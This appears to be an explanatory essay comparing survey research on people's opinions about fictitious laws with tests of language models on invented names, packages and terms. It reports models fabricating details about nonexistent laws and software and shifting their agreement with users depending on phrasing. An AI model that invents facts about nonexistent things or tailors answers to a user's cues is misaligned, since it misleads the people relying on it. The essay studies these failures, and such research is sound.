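Compared with the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?", adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 points in the newer GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude models showed the same pattern, with a 7-point rise in Claude 3 Haiku and a 39-point drop in Sonnet 5.5. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, much of the older models' extra agreement disappeared, so part of it was a habit of saying "yes". The newer models still agreed less when "right?" was added.

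However, newer models have not become skeptical of users in general. In 103 of the 106 models, "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?", by 27 points on average. In 105, agreement rose when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before the neutral question. The size of the "right?" effect also depends on which neutral question it is compared with. "Right?" lowered agreement by an average of 7 points compared with the neutral question above, but by 17 compared with "Should I go with Luna?"

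Whether Luna is the better name is a matter of opinion, so these results may not carry over to questions of fact. But they suggest that "Congress passed the Federal Lantern Act, right?" is a poor way to test whether a current model goes along with a false premise. The model may reject the premise when the sentence ends in "right?" but accept it when the sentence ends in "maybe?" or is a plain statement. A test should include all three wordings.

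### The order of the options

In surveys, people who read a list of answers tend to choose early options, while those who hear it tend to choose late ones. Krosnick and Presser suggest that readers settle for the first acceptable answer, whereas listeners remember the last option best. Language models read the list too, but not all of them favor early options. *GYROval* (2026) describes the direction of their option bias as disputed, though its size is well established.

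Labels can matter as much as position. Brucks and Toubia, in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, found that Llama 3.1 chose the first answer in 58 percent of comparisons. When one of the answers was labeled "B", the model chose that answer 77 percent of the time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral choices.

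Differences in model and task explain much of the disagreement between studies. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffled the answer choices on law school admission questions. Leading models changed their answers on 0.5 to 6.2 percent of questions and small models on 25 to 30 percent, but neither group favored a particular position. These questions have correct answers, which the leading models usually gave.

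Models can slightly favor options listed early when a question has no correct answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Claude chose 29,580 times among five responses to international crises, listed in random order. It chose the first option 22.1 percent of the time and the second 18.8 percent, when each should have received 20 percent. With so many trials, the difference is not due to chance, but it would rarely change a conclusion. *CCD-Bench* (2025) also found a slight lean toward the first of ten options across 17 models.

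Long lists have a larger effect. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 options, and most concentrated their choices near the beginning. Reversing the numbers on the options made little difference, so the cause was position rather than low numbers. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that a weak model judging answers about videos chose the first option, "A", too often and the last, "F", too rarely. Leading models did not favor the first option, but they also chose the last one too rarely.

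This matters for invented items because "I do not know this law" is often the last option. A model that avoids last options will abstain too rarely, and moving the option to the top could make the same model look more cautious. Researchers should rotate the option's position and label, and report how often the model chose it in each place. According to *GYROval*, varying the order is the only workable remedy when a company's service returns only text, because corrections that use the model's internal probabilities are impossible.

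Researchers can also remove the answer options. Huang let models state their decisions in their own words and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of replies, and they agreed on 99.3 percent of those that both scored. An open question about the Federal Lantern Act would not offer a first option, a letter "A" or a "no" for models to favor.

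## Where the content of a fabricated answer comes from

If a model replies that Congress passed the Federal Lantern Act in 1912 to make railroad lamps safer, neither the year nor the lamps can come from knowledge of the act, because it does not exist. The opinions people gave about the Public Affairs Act, which is also fictitious, could not come from knowledge of it either. Converse thought that people without opinions answer more or less at random, while most later researchers think that people guess what an unfamiliar name means and then give their opinion of whatever they guessed.

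The explanation matters because people often check a model's answer by asking again. If fabricated content is random, the second answer will probably differ from the first and expose the fabrication. If the model guesses from the name, it may make the same guess twice, and the agreement will be misleading.

### Converse's coin flip

Converse tested his explanation on the interviews of 1956, 1958 and 1960. Smith reports that the correlation between people's answers two years apart was only about 0.3 to 0.5. Converse doubted that so many people had really changed their minds. The overall division of opinion hardly moved, so switches in one direction must have almost balanced switches in the other. Answers four years apart also agreed about as well as answers two years apart, although people had had twice as long to change their minds.

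He proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which everyone either has a fixed opinion or answers by chance. Suppose the chance answers are fair coin flips, and 30 out of 100 people switch sides between the first two interviews. People with fixed opinions never switch and half of the coin-flippers do, so there must be 60 coin-flippers and 40 people with opinions. The 70 people who gave the same answer twice are the 40 with opinions and 30 coin-flippers who repeated their answer by chance.

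If opinion is evenly divided, the correlation between two interviews is 1 − 2*s*, where *s* is the share of people who switch. Here *s* is 0.3, so the correlation is 0.4. It stays at 0.4 over four years because people who answer at random are as likely to have switched after four years as after two. If everyone instead had a 30 percent chance of really changing sides every two years, the correlation over four years would fall to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

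The model also predicts that the 30 people who switched will give unrelated answers in the second and third interviews, because they are all coin-flippers. Among the other 70, the correlation should be 40/70, or about 0.57. Converse's real data fit this kind of prediction almost perfectly on the question about housing and electric power. The fit was close on the other questions, but some people seemed to have really changed their minds. Converse later added that the coin could be biased, so random answers need not divide evenly.

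### The reply that the questions were poor

Achen's explanation, that people have stable opinions but vague questions add error to their answers, fits the same pattern, because the error would weaken the correlation equally over two years and over four. The constant correlation is therefore evidence against gradual changes of mind, but it can't distinguish Converse's explanation from Achen's.

Pierce and Rose (1974), in *Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, also allowed people's answers to vary around a stable attitude, and concluded that Converse had severely underestimated how many people had attitudes. Smith objects that they assumed much of what they set out to prove. If all variation in a person's answers counts as variation around a real attitude, inconsistent answers can never show that the person has no attitude.

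Other evidence is mixed. If people who switch sides have no opinions, they should tend to be less interested in politics and less educated. Achen and Robert Erikson found no such relationship, and neither did Smith when he repeated the analysis. But someone who follows politics closely may still ignore a particular issue. Schuman and Presser found that people who considered an issue important answered more consistently about it.

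Random answers should also be unrelated to a person's answers on other issues. Smith measured how strongly answers about housing and electric power were associated with answers on other domestic issues, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. For people who had answered consistently, the average was 0.45 in 1956 and 0.41 in 1958. For those who had switched, it was 0.09 and 0.13, close to the zero that Converse's model predicts. Erikson compared all eight issues and found averages of 0.60 for consistent people and 0.29 for those who switched, so on most issues the people who switched were not simply answering at random.

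Achen's explanation cannot account for opinions about fictitious issues, because people have no stable attitude toward them for a bad question to distort. But people with no opinion on an invented act can still have a reason for their answer.

### Three routes to an answer

Smith suggests three common reasons why people answer questions about fictitious issues. In mistaken identity, they confuse the invented thing with something real. Hartley's students, for example, may have taken "Wallonians" for Walloons. In imputed meaning, they believe the thing exists but don't know what it is, so they guess from its name and the rest of the question. In disguised ignorance, they also believe it exists but have no idea what the question is about, and choose blindly to avoid saying "don't know".

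Disguised ignorance is closest to Converse's coin flip, but Smith thinks many of the answers came from imputed meaning. In his account, Schuman and Presser's respondents seem to have supported the Monetary Control Act because they supported programs to curb inflation and took the act for one. Their logic was fine, but the act dealt with bank regulation. Clear cases of people confusing the act with a particular real bill seem to have been rare.

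Schuman and Presser also found that answers about the two obscure acts were correlated with confidence in government, so the answers were not all random. Respondents' spontaneous remarks showed that they thought they were discussing a real issue. However, answers about the Monetary Control Act divided about evenly, which the inflation explanation does not easily explain, since presumably few Americans in 1980 wanted more inflation. Some people may have distrusted the government's remedy or interpreted "monetary control" differently, and others may have chosen blindly.

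Sturgis and Smith found further signs in Britain that respondents read meaning into fictitious issues. Labour voters were significantly more likely than others to support the Agricultural Trade Bill. Sturgis and Smith suspect that people associated it with aid and debt relief for poor countries, which were prominent issues in 2006 and popular on the left. Labour voters were less likely to support the Monetary Control Bill, perhaps because it sounded like a tightening of government finances, but this difference was not statistically significant.

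These interpretations are speculative, as Sturgis and Smith acknowledge. Only about 115 people took a side on the agricultural bill, and nobody asked them what they thought it was. It is also hard to disprove from such data that respondents imputed a meaning to the bill, because a shared guess could explain answers that follow party lines and different guesses could explain answers that don't. The experiment by Strack and colleagues on the "educational contribution" is stronger evidence because the researchers varied the preceding question, which served as the clue, and the answers changed with it.

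### Naming a party

In 1995 the Washington Post also changed the clues, telling respondents that President Clinton wanted to repeal the fictitious Public Affairs Act. According to Brookings' *The Obamacare repeal and the illusion of public opinion* (2017), 43 percent gave an opinion, with Democrats agreeing with Clinton and Republicans disagreeing. That is more than the 33 percent in Cincinnati, but the two polls surveyed different populations many years apart, so Clinton's name may not explain the difference.

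YouGov's 2013 British version allows a better comparison because one group heard no party's name. In that group, 9 percent supported repeal and 9 percent opposed it. Other groups heard that some Conservative or some Labour politicians had called for repeal. Jonathan Jones, in *Should the Public Affairs Act 1975 be repealed?*, gives Labour voters' answers, shown here in percent.

| Who wanted repeal | Supported repeal | Opposed repeal | Gave an opinion |
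|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody named | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Some Conservative politicians | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Some Labour politicians | 19 | 4 | 23 |

Labour voters split about evenly when the question named nobody, but they opposed repeal when Conservatives wanted it and supported it when their own party did. Mentioning the Conservatives also seems to have led more of them to answer, while mentioning Labour only changed which side they took. Jones warns that these groups were small, so the difference between 23 and 34 percent may not be reliable. According to YouGov's *The degree of tribal partisanship in the UK is high*, Conservative voters reacted similarly, with 23 percent opposing repeal when Labour wanted it.

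In the American version, 39 percent of Republicans opposed repeal when told that President Obama wanted it, and 28 percent of Democrats opposed it when told that Republicans in Congress wanted it. YouGov concluded that partisanship is stronger in the United States than in Britain. But the American version named a president, while the British one mentioned only "some" politicians, and a president may provoke a stronger reaction in any country.

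The party experiments are good evidence against Converse's model for at least some of the answers, because respondents who answered at random would have ignored the politicians. The results fit the idea that respondents imputed a meaning to the act, although they may have imputed very little. A Labour voter could have answered without guessing what the act does, just by assuming that a law the Conservatives want to abolish is probably worth keeping.

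An even split without such a clue is harder to interpret. In March 2014, HuffPost and YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about repealing the invented Ukraine Administrative Adjustment Act of 2005, and 12 percent supported repeal while 12 percent opposed it. This split could come from random answers or from two groups with opposite ideas of what the act was.

### What each account predicts for a language model

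The accounts make different predictions about what a model will write. Researchers can test these predictions more thoroughly on models than on people because they can ask a model the same question many times.

| Source of the content | Asking again | Changing a word in the name | Comparison with real things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | The content varies | No more effect than asking again | Any match is accidental |
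| Imputed meaning | The content mostly repeats | The content changes to fit the new word | The content fits the words but need not match any one real thing |
| Mistaken identity | The content mostly repeats | The content changes if the name stops resembling the real one | The details are true of something with a similar name |

Repeating a question is informative only if the model's answers can vary. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects each word choice. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so it normally gives the same answer every time, wherever the content of that answer comes from. The researcher therefore needs many answers at a higher temperature, each from a separate conversation.

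A model that repeats its answer about a nonexistent law may not have guessed it from the name. It could be like Converse's biased coin and give the same stock answer, such as 1934, for every law it doesn't know. Changing the name shows whether the answer depends on it.

Research on people suggests that names can have such an effect. In *Manipulating Public Law Favorability*, Brian Christopher Jones (2013) gave Scottish undergraduates laws with five types of short title and found that they rated laws with "evocative" titles higher than laws with descriptive or technical ones. The study was exploratory and the effect was small.

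### Changing one word of an invented law

Suppose a researcher checks that neither the Federal Lantern Act nor the Federal Orchard Act exists, then collects 20 answers from a model about what each law regulated. Let *W* be the probability that two answers about the same law agree, and *B* the probability that an answer about one law agrees with an answer about the other.

If the model ignores the name and chooses at random among ten subjects, both *W* and *B* will be about 0.1. If it gives the same answer for every law, both will be 1. Neither result shows any influence of the name, because *W* and *B* are equal.

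Now suppose that 80 percent of the answers about the Lantern Act mention lamp safety and 20 percent mention historic lighthouses. For the Orchard Act, 80 percent mention fruit pests and 20 percent mention farm loans. *W* is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 for each law, and *B* is zero because the two laws have no topics in common. The name clearly influences the content, and the topics suggest imputed meaning.

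A third name can test whether the model mistakes a fictitious law for a real one. "Federal Deed Act" differs by one letter from the Federal Seed Act of 1939. If the model writes about property records, it has probably guessed the law's subject from the word "deed". If it describes seed labels and gives the date 1939, it has reproduced facts about the real law. A name this close to a real one would be a fault in an ordinary test, but this test requires it. A model that says it assumes the user means the Federal Seed Act has corrected the name and should not count as confused.

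The researcher should score each detail separately, because details in the same answer can come from different sources. In Mistral 7B's reply about the invented "Delta Air train crash", for example, the airline's name and the word "train" could easily have suggested the airport shuttle. They do not explain the exact date Mistral gave, which could be random or belong to another event.

### Code for packages that do not exist

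Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 downloadable language models 270 requests that nobody could fulfill, many of them naming software packages (published code that programmers reuse) or features that do not exist. In 18 percent of the fabrications about plausible but nonexistent things, the model wrote ordinary code using only real components and attached the invented name to it, for example in a comment or the name of a function.

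This looks like imputed meaning based mainly on the rest of the request. Many requests stated what the package was supposed to do, such as sanitizing text or matching patterns, and a model could write code for that purpose without relying on the package's name. Respondents who used Clinton's name to decide about the Public Affairs Act also relied on information in the question.

In another 77 percent of these fabrications, the code tried to install, import or call something nonexistent. The examples suggest several sources for the details. When asked about "-Zsecure-runtime", an invented option for the Rust compiler, gpt-oss 120B answered that it was unstable and required the experimental "nightly" version. Real Rust options that begin with "-Z" do require this version, so the model seems to have inferred this detail from the prefix.

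DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote instructions for an invented JavaScript package, "dotenv-vault-lite", that included a configuration function with options called "path", "encoding" and "debug". The real and popular package dotenv has a function with these options. The model may have confused the two packages (mistaken identity), or it may have guessed that a "lite" version would work like the original (imputed meaning). Asking the same model about an invented package with the same purpose but without "dotenv" in its name would help to distinguish these explanations.

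Other details look like stock answers. DeepSeek gave the invented Rust package "regex_jit" the version number 0.1.0, which Rust's standard tool assigns to every new package. The models avoided fabrication on 86 percent of requests with a misspelled package name, often by using the real package, but they fabricated answers to 94 percent of requests for nonexistent JavaScript packages with ordinary-looking names.

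Dasu and colleagues give good evidence that requests and names supply much of the content. But they took only one answer per request, nearly always at temperature zero, so their study can't show whether the details would change from one answer to the next. It therefore doesn't rule out random choice for details that neither the request nor the name determines.

The study also found that 19 percent of all fabrications, a total that includes those about impossible tasks, contained a warning that something might not exist or might be impossible, followed by the code anyway. Smith's list has no category for this kind of answer, since people in all three of its categories believe that the thing is real. A model can express doubt about a name and still supply content for it, so an imputed meaning does not prove that the model failed to detect a problem.

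### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar nonsense

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of well-known fiction and newly invented names on 21 models, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. A fictional statement might place Bikini Bottom, home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, in the Pacific Ocean. A synthetic one might place the invented city of Norminsk in the invented Jamoates.

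The researchers put 100 statements of one kind at the start of a prompt, then asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. They counted the true statements that a model accepted without this introduction but not with it. For cities, the median model stopped accepting 27 percent after fictional statements and 51 or 53 percent after synthetic ones, depending on how the researchers made the synthetic names.

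These results suggest that models treat familiar fiction differently from unfamiliar inventions, even though neither describes the real world. They don't show where fabricated content comes from, because the models only chose among three answers about real things. A long list of nonsense could also make a model less likely to accept whatever follows. The study is compatible with both imputed meaning and mistaken identity, which depend on what a model has learned about similar names, but it doesn't directly support either.

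Dies and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to distinguish true statements from others. When they relabeled the synthetic statements as true and retrained the probe, fewer than 2 percent of the true statements about cities lost their classification as true. This figure and the 51 percent measure different things, because the probe experiment changed only the probe's training labels and did not have the models read the 100 statements. The difference therefore doesn't show that models retain beliefs internally that they abandon in their answers.

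### Signals that a name is known

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for signs that they recognize a name. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. The researchers asked about athletes, films, cities and songs, and called an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts about it right and "unknown" if it got everything wrong. Some features were active mainly for known entities and others mainly for unknown ones, across all four categories.

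The researchers then changed these features artificially. When they strengthened the signal for unknown things, the model refused questions about known things. When they strengthened the signal for known things, the model refused less often and made up facts about unknown ones. The features therefore help determine whether the model answers. But the unknown things in their main collection were real, so the signal probably reflects familiarity rather than existence. An obscure real law and an invented one might produce the same signal.

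*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. When researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, the model declined to answer. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he had not written. Anthropic's explanation is that the model answered because it recognized Karpathy's name, although it did not know the answer.

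The Karpathy example shows how an invented name could lead to a fabrication by resembling a familiar one. The resemblance might activate the signal for known names even if the model takes none of its details from the real thing. The model would then answer because of mistaken identity, but produce the content by imputing a meaning to the name or choosing at random. Both studies used models from 2024, and newer models may have a different way of deciding whether to answer.

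Anthropic's researchers also activated the features for known answers when the question was about Michael Batkin. The model's answer was then quite consistently that he played chess. This consistency is evidence against an unbiased random choice, but nothing in the name suggests chess, so the model may have had a stock answer for unknown people. Repeating the experiment with several invented names would help to settle this. Chess for every name would suggest a stock answer, while skiing for a Norwegian-sounding name and football for a Brazilian-sounding one would suggest that the content comes from the names.

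## Which people and which models answer most

If people answer questions about invented laws by guessing what the names mean, some people should guess more readily than others. The American studies of the 1980s suggested that less educated people were more likely to answer. Later research found that a strong interest in politics, or a belief in one's own expertise, also makes people more likely to do so. Language models also differ, and larger or more specialized ones are not reliably better.

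### Education

In the American studies, less educated respondents and Black respondents were more likely to take a side on the fictitious or obscure acts. Bishop and colleagues found the same in 1986 with three fictitious issues.

The education result is surprising because ordinary questions show the opposite. Smith reports in *Educated Don't Knows* that people who did not finish high school typically fail to answer an attitude question two to three times as often as people with a college education. The gap grows as the subject becomes more remote from daily life, from negligible when people rate their own happiness to large when they judge foreign affairs. Among questions about confidence in institutions, it is smallest for religion, television and medicine, and largest for Congress, the Supreme Court and the executive branch.

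The education gap in "don't know" answers begins to shrink on very hard questions. Schuman and Presser asked whether Portugal's new military government was trying to move toward democracy. Without a filter, the less educated said "don't know" more often by 16 percentage points, which Smith considers small for such a difficult question. He suggests that educated people also had little relevant information. When the question was about a fictitious act, which nobody has any information about, the educated were the ones who said "don't know" more often.

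The reversal occurred only without a filter. Sturgis and Smith first report that the education effect appeared in the unfiltered versions, but then write that it "related only to the filtered versions" and was therefore of limited generality, because pollsters rarely use filters. Smith's figures confirm the first statement. With a filter, the difference in nonresponse between the least and most educated was only 1.6 points for the Monetary Control Act, 0.1 for the Agricultural Trade Act and −1.2 for the repeal of the Public Affairs Act. The rarity of filters therefore makes the effect more relevant to ordinary polls.

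Smith thinks less educated people may be more easily confused about issues, more willing to read a meaning into them, or under more pressure to hide their ignorance. Bishop and colleagues found some evidence against the last explanation. Willingness to admit ignorance, which they measured with one item from a standard psychological scale, had little or no relationship to giving opinions on fictitious issues. But a single item is a weak measure, and people may behave differently in front of an interviewer.

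### Knowledge and interest in politics

Education is only a rough guide to what people know about politics. Sturgis and Smith measured political knowledge directly with a three-question quiz, and asked respondents how self-confident and how interested in politics they were. They used logistic regression, which estimates how each characteristic changes the odds of taking a side when the others stay the same.

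People who knew more were less likely to take a side on the fictitious bills, but people who said they were more interested in politics were more likely to. On the Agricultural Trade Bill, each step up the interest scale multiplied the odds of taking a side by about 2.5. For someone with a 10 percent chance of taking a side, one step would raise that chance to about 22 percent, and a second step would raise it to about 41 percent.

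Interest had a statistically significant effect on answers about both bills, but knowledge did so only for the trade bill. Sturgis and Smith attribute the latter result to their short quiz, which could not measure knowledge precisely. Education made no difference for either bill, and they suggest that in the American studies it had stood in for knowledge. The middle option on the British card may also have contributed, since it worked as a weak filter and the American education effect disappeared with a filter.

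Half of the respondents, chosen at random, rated their interest in politics before hearing about the bill, and the rest rated it afterwards. Interest had a stronger effect when people rated it first, although the difference was significant only for the trade bill. People who have just called themselves very interested in politics may feel they ought to have a view on the next political question. Sturgis and Smith warn that surveys that ask about interest early, as many do, may collect more nonattitudes about real policies.

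Self-confident people were more likely to take a side on the Monetary Control Bill, but not on the trade bill. Sturgis and Smith thought confident people might be more willing to risk a guess. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* partly supports this explanation. It found a moderate correlation between confidence and overclaiming (claiming to know things that do not exist), but no relationship between overclaiming and attitudes to risk.

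### Invented parties in the 2019 European election

Few people follow agricultural trade, so it is easy to be wrong about a bill on it. De Geus and Green (2021), in *Attention! The meanings of attention to politics in surveys*, chose a subject that was hard to avoid. Just after Britain's European Parliament election of May 2019, when Brexit dominated the news, 9,426 members of an internet panel saw a list of twelve parties, five of them invented, and said which ones they had heard of.

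| Party | Status | Had heard of it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brexit Party | Real | 91 |
| Change UK | Real | 78 |
| The Remain Party | Invented | 37 |
| Women's Equality Party | Real | 19 |
| Leave Means Leave Party | Invented | 16 |
| Friends of the Environment | Invented | 14 |
| Pirate Party | Real | 13 |
| Pro-Business Alliance | Invented | 10 |
| Men's Equality Party | Invented | 5 |

Almost three times as many people recognized the invented Remain Party as the real Pirate Party. Some of them may have been thinking of the parties that campaigned to remain in the European Union. Leave Means Leave was a real campaign group, so people who recognized a party of that name could also have been thinking of the group. The 5 percent who recognized the Men's Equality Party may be a better guide to how often people recognize an invented party without such confusion, although its name also resembles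 that of a real party.

People who said they paid more attention to politics were more likely to recognize the invented parties. The odds of recognizing the Leave Means Leave Party were roughly four times as high at the top of the 0-to-10 attention scale as at the bottom, while the odds for the Remain Party were only about a third higher. Education had no consistent effect. Postgraduates were less likely than people without qualifications to recognize the Remain Party but more likely to recognize the invented parties unrelated to Brexit.

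De Geus and Green then divided respondents by their score on four factual questions about the EU. Among those who knew less than average, people who paid more attention to politics were more likely to falsely recognize the parties. Among those who knew more, attention made no difference to false recognition of the Leave Means Leave Party, but more attentive people were less likely to falsely recognize the Remain Party. Attention to politics therefore seems to mean different things in the two groups. De Geus and Green suspect that some of the less knowledgeable respondents were trying to look like good citizens.

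That can explain only some of the false recognition. People with high attention and low knowledge made up 15 percent of the sample. Nearly half of them (about 7 percent of the sample) recognized the Remain Party, compared with 37 percent of all respondents, but they made up less than a fifth of the people who recognized it.

### Feeling like an expert

People interested in a topic may actually know more about it, so it is hard to separate what people know from what they think they know in a survey. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning addressed this problem experimentally in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015).

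*Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study by Atir and colleagues in which 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms were invented, including "pre-rated stocks" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms, regardless of their actual knowledge. Warning people that some terms were fictitious did not weaken the relationship, which Atir and colleagues took as evidence that people were not just trying to impress the researchers.

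Another experiment changed how expert people felt by randomly assigning them an easy quiz on famous American cities, a hard quiz on obscure places, or no quiz. Those who took the easy quiz then rated their knowledge of geography more highly and were more likely to claim familiarity with nonexistent places, such as Cashmere, Oregon. Because the assignment was random, real differences in knowledge cannot explain the result.

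Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 of their own studies in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* and found that people who knew more about a subject were less likely to claim knowledge of invented terms in it. The effect was modest, and it was strongest among people who considered themselves experts. Similarly, in the British results, knowledge reduced answers about the fictitious bills, while interest increased them.

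A little education can increase people's confidence faster than it teaches them the limits of their knowledge. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning compared students who had taken an introductory finance class with students in another class. The finance students claimed more familiarity with bogus finance terms. A class on psychology and law had a similar effect, which was still detectable two years later. In follow-up experiments, people randomly assigned to brief training on GPS overclaimed knowledge of GPS terms more than people trained on another topic. Atir and Dunning attribute this partly to a feeling of expertise and partly to the basic understanding people gained from the training, which helped them find a plausible interpretation for an unknown term.

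### Larger models

Larger models usually know more, so if knowledge protected models from fabrication, larger ones should fabricate less often when asked about invented names. Jung and Gonen compared models of different sizes within two families on subsets of PhantomBench. The number in each model's name is how many billions of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) it has. The table shows how often each model failed to abstain, as a simple average over questions about existence, meaning, date and place.

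| Model | Invented terms (%) | Invented entities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.2 | 19.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 9.6 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.3 | 21.0 |

Qwen 3 improved with size up to 14B but was much worse at 32B. The 32B model supplied places for 43 percent of the invented entities, compared with 16 percent for the 14B model. Llama 3 70B did worse than the 8B model on every comparison except the one asking whether invented terms exist.

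Something other than size may have caused these reversals. Alibaba trained its Qwen models up to 14B partly to imitate larger ones but trained the 32B model differently, so the sudden change could reflect the training method. Llama 3 8B may look good because it often abstains, even on common real names. Jung and Gonen did not include the 32B and 70B models in their comparison with real names, so it is unclear whether these models are worse at recognizing invented things or more willing to answer any question.

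Other tests from 2026 also found that a model's size is an unreliable guide to how often it fabricates answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) gave models long documents and asked about entities that did not exist. With documents of about 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B fabricated answers to 40 percent of the questions. The 70B model again did worse, at 49.5 percent, and the 405B model did best, at 26.5 percent. The paper concludes that a model's family matters more than its size. Document length also mattered a lot for at least some models. GLM 4.6's fabrication rate rose from 7 percent at 32,000 tokens to almost 70 percent at 200,000.

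Dasu and colleagues tested models with requests involving plausible-sounding software packages and features that do not exist. Average fabrication rates were 88 percent among the smallest models, 71 percent among mid-sized models and 61 percent among the largest. With only 17 models, this trend could be due to chance. Their best comparison is between two gpt-oss models, which share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The smaller one fabricated on 79 percent of these requests and the larger one on 80 percent. MiniMax-M3, a very large model, fabricated on only 31 percent, but other large models did not do nearly as well.

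Larger models fabricate less often on some real subjects. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) examined successive claims in longer answers and found that, in the Qwen 3 family, the chance that an unsupported claim followed a supported one fell from 74 to 29 percent as size increased. But the ratio of the risk after an unsupported claim to the risk after a supported one grew, so one fabrication was a stronger sign that another would follow. Part of this growth is arithmetic, because the ratio's denominator fell. If the risk after an unsupported claim were 80 percent at every size, the ratio would still rise from about 1.1 to 2.8. Even so, a large model that accepts an invented name may be more likely to invent details about it than its usual accuracy would suggest.

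### Specialized models

Jung and Gonen also compared models trained for medicine or law with more general counterparts, using invented terms from the same field. They expected the specialized models to recognize the terms as fake more often.

| Field | General model (%) | Specialized model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1 | MedGemma 4B: 47.2 |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8 | BioMistral 7B: 76.0 |
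| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8 | SaulLM 7B: 89.7 |

MedGemma fabricated about half as often as its general counterpart, while BioMistral and SaulLM fabricated more often than theirs. A hospital or law firm therefore cannot assume that a specialized model is safer. MedGemma's lower rate may not come from better medical knowledge. Jung and Gonen did not test it on real medical terms, and it may have become less likely to answer in general.

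*Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad (2026)* found a clearer advantage for specialization. Chemistry models made substantially fewer fabricated claims in their reasoning than general reasoning models, although about one in seven claims from the best released chemistry model was still fabricated. Rewarding a model for well-grounded reasoning steps reduced the share of fabricated claims to 4.3 percent. But the tasks were chemistry problems, and a model that reasons accurately about a real molecule may still describe an imaginary one.

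### Models that reason before answering

Jung and Gonen classed two models as reasoning models, GPT-OSS 20B and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1. Both did much better when asked whether a thing existed than on the other questions. DeepSeek-R1 treated 9 percent of the invented terms as real when asked directly, but explained the meaning of 67 percent.

Jung and Gonen had no non-reasoning version of either model, so their comparison cannot show that reasoning caused the problem. The Qwen 3 models, which they did not class as reasoning models, also reason before answering unless the user turns this off. Kirichenko and colleagues compared reasoning versions with the models they came from and found that the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. This matched comparison is better evidence that training for reasoning can do harm.

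More reasoning by the same model seemed to reduce fabrication. When Jung and Gonen raised GPT-OSS 20B from low to medium reasoning effort, its average fabrication rate fell from 47 to 29 percent for terms and from 51 to 42 percent for entities. However, at medium effort the model often ran out of space before it reached an answer, and the rates exclude those cases. If it would have fabricated in most of them, the exclusions explain part of the drop.

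The GPT-OSS result is a reason not to assume that explanations of people's answers also apply to models. Atir and colleagues found that knowledgeable people judged terms more automatically, while less knowledgeable people deliberated more and may have talked themselves into a false sense of familiarity. Reasoning models might appear to do the same, but then extra effort should have made GPT-OSS worse, and it did not.

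### Whether the human explanation applies to models

The results for BioMistral and SaulLM resemble those of the finance students, who learned some finance and then claimed to know terms that did not exist. One of Atir and Dunning's two explanations could apply directly to a model. Training on legal text teaches a model how legal terms are built and what kinds of things they refer to, which may help it construct a meaning for "contempt bonis", one of PhantomBench's invented legal terms. The other explanation, a feeling of expertise, has no measured counterpart in these models. Specialized training may also have taught them to answer more questions, or weakened an earlier tendency to abstain.

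Researchers could adapt the geography experiment to test whether telling a model how much it knows affects its answers. They would ask the same ten questions about real federal laws in every conversation, then tell the model at random that it had answered either nine or two correctly. Next they would ask when Congress passed an invented law, such as the Federal Lantern Act, or an obscure real one. If the high score led the model to give more dates for invented laws but no more correct dates for real ones, the model would be behaving like the people who took the easy quiz. The high score might simply encourage it to answer anything, so some conversations should use a medical quiz instead. In people, feeling expert in a subject led to overclaiming mainly in that subject.

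A second experiment would test the effect of specialized training. Researchers would make four copies of one general model and train two on legal text and two on cooking text. In each pair, they would also train one copy only on answerable questions and the other on a mix that included questions whose correct reply was "I don't know". They would then test all four on real and invented terms from both law and medicine. If legal knowledge makes invented legal terms easier to interpret, both legal copies should fabricate more than the cooking copies about those terms, but not about medical ones. If training only on answerable questions causes fabrication, the copies trained that way should fabricate more in both fields, including the cooking copy.

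## Scoring the answers and planning the comparison

Any test that uses invented names needs a rule for which replies count as fabrications. Survey respondents mostly classify their own answers by choosing a side or saying "don't know", but a language model usually replies in sentences that researchers have to classify.

### What a yes-or-no code misses

Jung and Gonen used a simple rule for PhantomBench. Their "hallucination rate" is the share of replies that do not abstain:

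HR = (replies that do not abstain) / (all replies)

They also divided the abstentions into five kinds. The table gives an invented example of each, in reply to "In what year did Congress pass the Federal Lantern Act?"
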